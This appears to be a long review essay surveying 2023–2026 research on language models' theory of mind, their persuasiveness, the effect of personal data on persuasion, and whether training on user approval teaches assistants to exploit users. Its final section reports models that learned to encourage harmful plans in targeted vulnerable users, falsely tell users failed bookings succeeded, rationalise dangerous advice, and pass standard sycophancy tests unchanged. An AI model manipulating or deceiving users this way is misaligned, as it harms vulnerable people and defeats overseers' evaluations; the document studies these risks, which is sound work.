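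Models that reason in writing before they answer are less easily led into mistakes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude and other models the tests on which most 2023 models had done worse than children aged 7 to 10. The models answered nearly all the Sally-Anne questions correctly, and GPT-5 made no mistakes on stories about lies, sarcasm and double bluffs.

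They also wrote new stories with the kinds of changes that had caused GPT-3 to fail. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude labeled this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it on walking in. Every model failed this type of story, although they handled most of the other changes well. The test used only a couple of stories of each type, so it can reveal a weakness but not how common such mistakes are.

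### Beliefs about beliefs

Some benchmarks add layers of belief to make the task harder, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such questions can be much easier than they look. If all four people watched the cake being moved and saw each other watching, that single event determines the answer. The paper found that only three of the 120 four-layer questions in the Hi-ToM benchmark required a separate event for each layer.

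On new questions without this shortcut, four recent models that had to answer directly averaged 73.5% with one layer and 20% with four. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92% to 32.5%. People also did poorly in a small pilot where they could not reread the stories, getting about 9% of the four- and five-layer questions right.

Influencing one person rarely takes four layers. A dishonest seller needs to know what the customer believes, and perhaps what the customer thinks the seller intends. GPT-6 Sol scored only 62% even with two layers. But You and colleagues also had the model write a list of who saw what, and used an ordinary program to look up the answers. With five layers, GPT-6 Sol scored 44% using step-by-step reasoning and 90% using this method. Someone could therefore build a system that scores well from a model that scores poorly alone.

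### From answering to acting

Answering a question about a character's belief is different from bringing that belief about. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested both with the same simulated scenes. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for instance, a model could send both of them there, send Liam out, and then move Ava. In the question version, the model read a story in which this had already happened and had to answer every question about it correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

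| Model | Answered the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the four models on questions but was by far the best at acting, so a company that screened them with questions alone would have ranked the most capable one last. It succeeded in 73% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong, not much below the 82% for those it had got right. It was also the only model to beat the human participants. However, the scenes are very simple. The characters go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious.

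Some models make poor choices because they confuse what they know with what someone else knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two AI players try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a chef and the other a carpenter, and the words are "oven", "saw", "knife" and "time". If only the chef knows the other's job, the chef should choose "saw", since the carpenter has no reason to think of cooking. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost every time in games like this, while most of the other models, many of them small, did so 20% to 30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's job, the sensible choice was the neutral word, "time". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with that unless it was instructed to consider what its partner knew.

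Success in a game does not prove that a model understands its opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm played an employer choosing whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three weaker models earned more when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though more than half of its predictions were wrong. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being less predictable.

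Ordinary assistants also fail to use what they know, as with the peanut allergy and the pad thai. Feng and colleagues paired each direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", with a request that the answer should affect, such as one for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. Systems recalled preferences about therapy and emotions better than any others but seldom acted on them, so forgetting does not explain this failure.

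To find out why, the researchers examined 722 cases in which Mem0, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, recalled a preference but did not act on it. Giving the model the original passage of conversation fixed 31% of the cases, so in those the system had failed to look it up. Another 53% needed a plain statement of the preference, because the model had not picked it out of the passage. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored even the plain statement. These failures do little to stop a company from exploiting users, because the company could write "this user is afraid of failure" directly into the assistant's instructions. The model would then not have to find or recognize the fact.

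### Finding out what someone knows and wants

The tests so far mostly give the model the facts it needs, but someone who wants to manipulate a stranger has to discover them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, the target knows five, and the two players want different things.

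The persuader cannot lie but can choose what to reveal. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target favors C and likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader can win the target over to A by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target chooses B.

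In every game, two of the nine facts must come out and two must not. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of revealing both useful ones, given that the harmful ones stay hidden. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6, so talking more does not help a persuader who knows nothing about the target.

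At first the target was a program that always chose the best proposal for itself given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and wishes truthfully. The persuader could see this information from the start in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask for it in the "hidden" condition. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, while people won 22%. People won 29% of the hidden games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview.

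o1-preview failed mainly because it didn't ask questions. When the rules made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of hidden games, though this variant had only 20 games. So o1-preview could use the answers well once something prompted it to ask. A developer could do that with a few lines of instructions, although a simple hint that it might want to ask about preferences was not enough.

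In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a later model, OpenAI's o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. Some targets played a role with assigned wishes, and others followed their own views. The figures are the shares of games the persuader won.

| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
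|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. Against people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, even though it asked role-playing targets about their knowledge or wishes an average of only 0.4 times per game. Some targets volunteered what they wanted, which made asking less necessary. That can't fully explain o3's success, because the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of these hidden games. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 also persuaded people through rhetoric and the amount of information it gave them, and in some games by changing what they cared about.

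The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. Each figure comes from 18 to 62 games, because more than half of the original games did not meet the inclusion criteria. In the hidden games, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance. The jump from 43% to 94% is the best sign in these experiments that knowing a real person's views helps o3 persuade them, but it lost statistical significance under looser rules for including games. The targets were not necessarily worse off, either. Those playing a role almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so much of this was persuasion rather than manipulation.

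### Predicting how far a belief will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether models can predict a real person's reaction. Its 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds and rated the statement again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had secret instructions to steer the person, either for their own good or in someone else's interest.

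Four models then read each conversation, along with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. Shen and colleagues compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions put people in order, was highest for GPT-4o at 0.436 and lowest for DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.362. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores raised DeepSeek's figure to 0.398 but barely changed the others. GPT-4o's rank correlation rose to 0.443, while its ordinary correlation fell slightly, from 0.460 to 0.453.

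A correlation of 0.46 is useful for ranking a large group of people but poor for judging an individual. If the changes followed a bell curve, GPT-4o would be right about 65% of the time when picking which of two random participants had moved further in the direction of the statement. Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting "no change" for everybody would have been only slightly worse. Without the personal information, the other three models were off by 15.6 to 16.6 points, which is no better than predicting no change.

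An operator with many users could still profit from such predictions, even though many of them would be wrong. Under the same bell-curve assumption, and with this study's spread of about 22 points, the tenth of users with the highest predicted change would actually move about 18 points more than average. A company could use the predictions to choose which users to follow up with an offer.

The test was also easier than the problem a manipulator faces. The models saw the whole conversation, including the person's replies, which may have shown whether the person was being persuaded. A manipulator has to predict the reaction before sending the message. The study also does not show that personal information is useless, because the replies may already have contained whatever the profile could add. The profile might still help before the first message, when there are no replies to read.

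It is also unclear how much better anyone could do, because nobody asked human judges to make the same predictions, and a person might place a slider differently from one minute to the next for no particular reason. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate. Looking for manipulative tactics in the text was no substitute for predicting the reaction. Of nine automated ratings that Shen and colleagues tried, eight had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137.

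### What a score implies about manipulation

Suppose a model answers every false-belief question correctly, and a company uses it to sell flood insurance. Given a full account of events, the model can probably infer that a customer who hasn't read the exclusions wrongly believes the policy covers the basement. That is enough to profit from the customer's mistake by keeping quiet. But the score is not evidence that the model would discover the mistake without such an account, or that it could predict whether a frightening story about floods would make this customer buy or walk away.

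Manipulation often works through emotions such as fear, while most of these tests concern beliefs about facts, such as where an object is or who saw it move. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show how models would handle desires, intentions or feelings. A model could be excellent at tracking who saw an object move and still be bad at recognizing what a particular person fears, or the reverse.

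A low score doesn't rule out risk either, since o3 persuaded people without learning much about them. Moore and colleagues expect theory of mind to matter more with people who examine arguments carefully, because a persuader would have to fit the argument to what those people know and value. They have not tested this. If they are right, a model with poor theory of mind would be least persuasive to careful listeners, and its score would be a poor measure of the risk to someone who is tired, upset or in a hurry.

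## Does knowing more about a person make persuasion stronger?

Giving an AI system information about the people it is trying to persuade has usually made it little more persuasive. In the largest experiment, with 76,977 people in Britain, the information increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Other studies seem to show much larger gains, including an 81.2% increase that later papers have repeated. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared personalized messages with different things.

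The personalization effect is how much an outcome changes when the same system has information about the person. A study measures something else if it compares a personalized AI message with a human's message, a message written for the wrong kind of person, or no message.

### Microtargeting before chatbots

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a persuasive message to fit an individual or a small group. It became notorious after the 2016 American presidential election, in which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on about 50 million voters to target ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that the press wrote at length about the power of such campaigns, while researchers had trouble showing that they worked. Several studies had found that a good political message persuades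 most groups by similar amounts, which would mean that tailoring messages adds little.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examined ads from the 2016 election that discouraged people from voting. About 13,500 people installed software that recorded the ads they saw in the last six weeks of the campaign. Non-white voters in the minority counties of battleground states received a disproportionate share of these ads. One sponsor, a Russian operation called the Internet Research Agency, picked its audience through Facebook interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr."

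Kim and colleagues then checked official voting records. Turnout was about 1.9 percentage points lower among people who had seen such ads than among otherwise similar people who had not. The study didn't assign the ads at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of this gap. Because the comparison group saw no such ads, the result also can't show how much the targeting added to the message's effect.

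The best-known evidence for a large effect comes from commercial advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues ran Facebook ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used people's page likes to find audiences of, for example, extraverts or introverts, and wrote different ads for each. Matching ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These are relative increases in rare events. If 2 viewers in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase raises that to 3. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw an ad, so the people who saw matching ads may have differed in other ways from those who saw the other ads.

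Results for political messages are more mixed. Tappin and colleagues (2023) used people's characteristics to choose which ready-made message to show them. When all the messages concerned the same issue, this targeting was on average about 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested, and using more than one characteristic didn't help. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tailored political ads to personality and found a small advantage, about 2,490 more people persuaded for every 100,000 who see an ad. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage remained when pop-ups alerted people to the targeting. A national campaign could benefit from an effect of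 this size even though no individual would notice it.

### Where the 81.2% comes from

Language models made it easy to write a separate message for every person. In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages about topics such as exercise, the environment and charity. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the personalized messages had more influence than non-personalized ones across four studies with 1,788 participants.

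The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

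GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with *a human who had no personal information*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Two equally persuasive opponents would have odds of 1, each winning half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. Odds of 1.812 mean winning 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%, of those comparisons, which is the other figure papers often quote.

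The 81.2% therefore combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no information to some. GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, so the increase splits into two factors:

1.812 = 1.219 × 1.487

Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the information multiplies them by a further 1.487. The second increase, 48.7%, is the effect of personalization. At that size, GPT-4 with the information would beat GPT-4 without it in about 60% of comparisons that don't end in a tie.

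Even that estimate is uncertain. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4, with a P value of 0.04. (Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.) In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which changed the P value to 0.07. The 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The correction did not much weaken the evidence, which was never strong, but the experiment is too small to rule out either no effect of personalization or a very large one.

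Later papers have made the comparison less clear. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* gives the 81.2% without saying what the increase is relative to. Dalmiere and colleagues name the human baseline but attribute the whole increase to personalization, and they used that figure to calculate how many participants their own experiment needed. The experiment had 835 participants in five groups. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to people's profiles moved opinions no further than a neutral text. No group read untailored GPT-4 texts, so this experiment could not measure the effect of personalization either.

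### Large experiments on political opinions

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age and party. Others read one tailored to characteristics they did not have, or one written for everybody. The figures show how many points each kind of message moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

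| Issue | Correct profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

In the NATO results, the message written with the correct profile was nearly six times as persuasive as the one written with the wrong profile, but a third less persuasive than the one written with no profile. A researcher who compared only the correct and wrong profiles would have concluded that GPT-4 is highly effective at microtargeting. On average, the difference between the correct profile and no profile was not statistically significant, and neither was the gain of about 0.13 points from each additional characteristic.

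Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 may have relied on crude ideas about what groups such as young Democrats believe. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

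Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, moved from single messages to conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. They tested 19 language models on 707 issues and supplied personal information in three ways:

- They put the person's opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained the model further on conversations that included this information plus nine demographic and political facts.
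- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from all this information which of several possible replies would persuade the person most.

Averaged across methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By contrast, an instruction to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points, so 0.43 points is roughly a 5% improvement on it. Given the narrow interval, the effect is almost certainly real and small, at least for British adults discussing politics.

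The system without personal information still read everything the person wrote during the conversation and could respond to their objections. Its 0.43-point disadvantage therefore measures only what a profile adds to a conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, and some of that may come from adapting to the person's replies. But a conversation also contains more arguments than one 200-word message, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Adapting to replies can't explain why profiles failed to help in Hackenburg and Margetts' earlier experiment, which involved no conversation.

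### Ads, donations and expert advice

Two papers compare language models with humans but provide little evidence about whether personalization makes persuasion stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), a language model and human experts wrote ads for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time. The model could therefore tailor ads about as well as the experts, but the comparison doesn't show whether tailoring made the ads more persuasive.

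Donation appeals are a better test because they involve real money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg showed each participant six short posts for cancer charities and let them give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Each post was generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a profile that was wrong on all four. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

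In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts written for the wrong profile. Tailored posts therefore raised 23% more than generic ones, though this was only about a quarter of a cent per post. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, but the second had new human writers, who tailored their appeals to people like themselves. Either the new writers or chance could explain why a gain appeared only in the second study.

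In both studies, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive when they were written for the wrong profile than when they were generic, but they did not penalize human writers in the same way. Participants in these experiments usually state their own characteristics, so the correct profiles are accurate. But an assistant that has to infer a profile will sometimes be wrong, though rarely about everything at once, and its mistakes will reduce whatever it gains from being right.

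Tailoring can also backfire when the profile is accurate. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts were exaggerating. With some participants, the assistant openly mentioned their background and then explained its points with comparisons from their job, studies or hobbies. With some, it used a warm style with praise and emojis. The arguments were otherwise the same for everyone.

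The plain assistant, which used neither personal comparisons nor warmth, was the most persuasive. It reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an assistant that used only one of these features. An assistant that used both was nearly as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant or how many changed their decision. In every group, more than half of the people who initially approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

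Yazan and colleagues suggest that mentioning someone's background may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that the comparisons diluted the arguments with irrelevant detail. The result applies to an obvious and rather superficial kind of personalization. A manipulator would more likely choose an argument to fit the person without saying why.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the measurements. Across all conversations, including those after participants were told, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in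 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

These differences are much larger than those in the political experiments, but the measurements may not have caused them. The chatbot that received the measurements also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. Wei and colleagues could have tested whether the measurements mattered by giving the other version the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 24 participants.

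### Five days with a personalized assistant

Most people use a personalized assistant many times, and it usually isn't trying to win an argument. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated contact makes people feel closer to such an assistant or rely on it more. In the study, 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, health, money and life events. A control group's assistant started afresh each day.

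People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalization, but it changed little else. Feelings of closeness and ratings of the assistant's competence and usefulness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalization didn't significantly affect regret about sharing information or comfort with asking chatbots for advice.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested reliance by asking participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalized groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group did. The group with memory accepted more of the possible ones, by about half a suggestion on average, but this result was exploratory and might not hold up in another study.

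After the first day, people with a personalized assistant said they were less likely to follow its advice than the control group did, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Being remembered can't explain this in the memory group, because the assistant had no stored memories yet. Its instructions on how to personalize, which the control group's assistant lacked, may have made its replies less convincing. The gap in the questionnaire group shrank over the following days.

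Akbulut and colleagues' most suggestive result was that the number of personal facts, opinions, feelings and experiences people revealed rose faster in the memory group, although people in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This was another exploratory finding, with a small effect. If the pattern is real, memory may help a system learn about its users even where it doesn't immediately help to influence them.

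The study's mostly negative results are limited evidence about manipulation. The assistant had no hidden goal, and it had instructions to let users lead the conversation, avoid emotional escalation and not speculate about facts they had not stated. Akbulut and colleagues also planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the British political experiments. They note that sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, might strengthen the effects of personalization, but they didn't test the combination.

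### Which explanations have the experiments tested?

Several differences between the studies could explain why their results disagree. Researchers have tested some of these differences within a single experiment, which is the most reliable way to see whether they matter.

| Possible explanation | Varied within an experiment? |
|---|---|
| Comparison message | Yes, with generic messages and wrong profiles |
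| Amount of personal data | Yes, from one to nine facts |
| Kind of personal data | Partly, but not demographics against an intimate history |
| Length of contact | Up to five days, with no attempt to persuade |
| Attitudes or behavior | Yes, by measuring both |
| Susceptibility of the person | Only by comparing broad groups, such as age groups |

The apparent effect of personalization depends most on what it is compared with. Yazan and colleagues point to political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every chatbot knew the participants' preferences, and personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. The fourth added an untailored chatbot, and the difference between it and the tailored one was not significant. Costello and colleagues had similar success, reducing belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but they also personalized every conversation. Much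 of the apparent effect of tailoring may have come from good arguments.

It is less clear which kinds of personal data make persuasion stronger. In a letter about Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating it as conclusive. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz think traits such as personality or moral values should work better than demographics, because people may not care much about their demographic group. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result didn't rule out an effect of AI personalization. The positive results for personality-based ads fit Teeny and Matz's view, but those studies also differed from the others in their messages, measures and participants.

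The British experiment with 76,977 people used each person's own reasons for their opinion as well as demographics, and still found that personalization added little. But a few sentences about immigration or taxes are very different from years of private conversations. None of these experiments tested whether knowing someone's fears, debts or recent losses helps a persuader more than knowing their demographics. In the persuasion game in the previous section, o3 seemed to do much better when it knew people's views, but the game was artificial, and the right facts determined what to say.

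More data also doesn't guarantee greater user-modeling depth, because a model may not know how to use it. Let f(m, θ) be how far message m moves a person of kind θ. The most that a persuader can gain from knowing θ is

gain = Σ_θ P(θ) · max over m of f(m, θ) − max over m of Σ_θ P(θ) · f(m, θ)

In the first term, each person gets the message that works best on them, and in the second, everyone gets the single message that works best on the whole group. The gain from tailoring can never be negative, since a persuader who knows everyone's type can still send everyone the same message. Yet tailoring made GPT-4 less persuasive on China and NATO. It had accurate facts about people but predicted their reactions wrongly, or failed to ignore the facts when it should have. A model that predicts reactions better could avoid this loss and might turn it into a gain.

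The formula also limits how much knowing about a person can add to persuasion. The limit is zero if one message works best on everyone, as in one version of the invented sales example. The reward model in the British experiment is the best evidence that the limit may be low for political arguments. It was trained on real conversations to predict which replies persuade people, and it also had information about the person, but using that information added less than 1 point. For other subjects, such as whether to end a relationship or take out a loan, the best argument may depend much more on the person.

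The effect of personalization over months is also unclear, because none of these studies compared persuasion with and without memory over that long. In the British experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose the 0.43 points from personalization fade at a similar rate, so that 40% is left after a month. With one conversation a month, the effect would level off at 0.43/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.7 points. With one a day, it would level off at about 14 points if every conversation added as much as the first. That is unlikely, because people get used to arguments and there is a limit to how far they can change their minds. But the range from 0.7 to 14 shows that we can learn little about long-term use from a single session.

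A message's effect on attitudes sometimes differs from its effect on behavior. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's style changed confidence in the experts but not decisions. In the donation studies, the rank correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave was only 0.34 to 0.38. Akbulut and colleagues describe Matz and colleagues' 2024 studies as relying partly on ratings of the messages, though the studies also measured willingness to pay or donate. Personalization can therefore make a message seem more persuasive without changing what people do. The reverse can also happen. In the second donation study, tailored posts raised more money overall, even though readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no higher than its generic ones.

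Finally, a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average of 0.43 points could mean 0.43 points for everybody, or 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such differences by gender, education, religion or politics, but tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people. Age is a poor stand-in for vulnerability, which may last only an evening. To measure the effect on the most susceptible people, researchers would have to identify those who are, for example, anxious or lonely, and have an AI system exploit this in some conversations. The experiments so far have mostly recruited paid volunteers to discuss public policy, small donations or everyday advice, so they provide very little evidence about this group.

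## Can an assistant come to exploit its users without anyone intending it?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI system what to argue for, but an assistant could come to exploit people without being told to if its training happens to reward exploitation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this result with simulated users. The evidence from real products is weaker. Training on users' approval has made some assistants more flattering, but the companies that reported this did not report that any assistant singled out vulnerable people.

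### How approval becomes the goal

Developers train assistants partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often reflect the judgments of paid annotators. Companies can also use free and plentiful signals from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general. When users score replies instead, they have often revealed a lot about themselves in the same conversation, and the assistant may have notes from earlier ones. The model can then learn what pleases each kind of user.

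Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users are susceptible, meaning that they give high ratings to replies that encourage a harmful plan. These invented figures are average ratings out of 10:

| | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the assistant's average rating. But if it encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice, its average is 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02, the highest possible. A company that tracked only the average would see a slight improvement.

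This strategy requires a good user model. If the assistant thinks that a user is susceptible with probability p, encouragement earns a higher expected rating than sound advice when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p), or p > 0.6

Before the assistant knows anything about the user, p is 2%. By Bayes' rule, raising it to 60% takes evidence that is about 74 times as common among susceptible users as among others. An assistant that can't find such evidence gets its best ratings by giving everyone sound advice. One with greater user-modeling depth can get higher ratings by exploiting susceptible users, even though the reward is the same and nobody has asked it to exploit anyone.

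### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users describe temptations such as taking drugs or stealing, and want encouragement.
- **Booking.** Users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and they can't see that it has failed.
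- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- **Politics.** Users ask questions that reveal their opinions.

Other language models played the users and rated the replies from the user's point of view. In each round, the top sixteenth of thousands of conversations got a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, according to a blog post that shares the paper's title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Training then made the assistant more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-down.

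Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of things people were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users in the therapy conversations. Each conversation came with background notes, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that other users made their own decisions. With only 2% of users susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly as when they made up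 a much larger share.

The researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. In a product with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, who could provide plenty of examples for the assistant to learn from.

The notes made susceptible users easy to identify. The result held even when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, because the model could use other differences between the two groups. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to use whatever cues are available, but not that the model could recognize a vulnerable person from a request for help with a spreadsheet. Williams and colleagues used the notes partly to stand in for what an assistant might learn over very long conversations.

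They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It sometimes wrote an explicit plan to exploit a user's weakness, but far more often it wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine, and the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence about the model's motives. But it suggests that a company can't rely on finding a stated intention to exploit people.

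### Why tests and filters failed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy. The scores often barely changed, and for the model trained with 2% susceptible users, they were no worse than before training. The tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior, so the model treated them like conversations with ordinary users. In the advice setting, the sycophancy score even improved as the model's behavior got worse.

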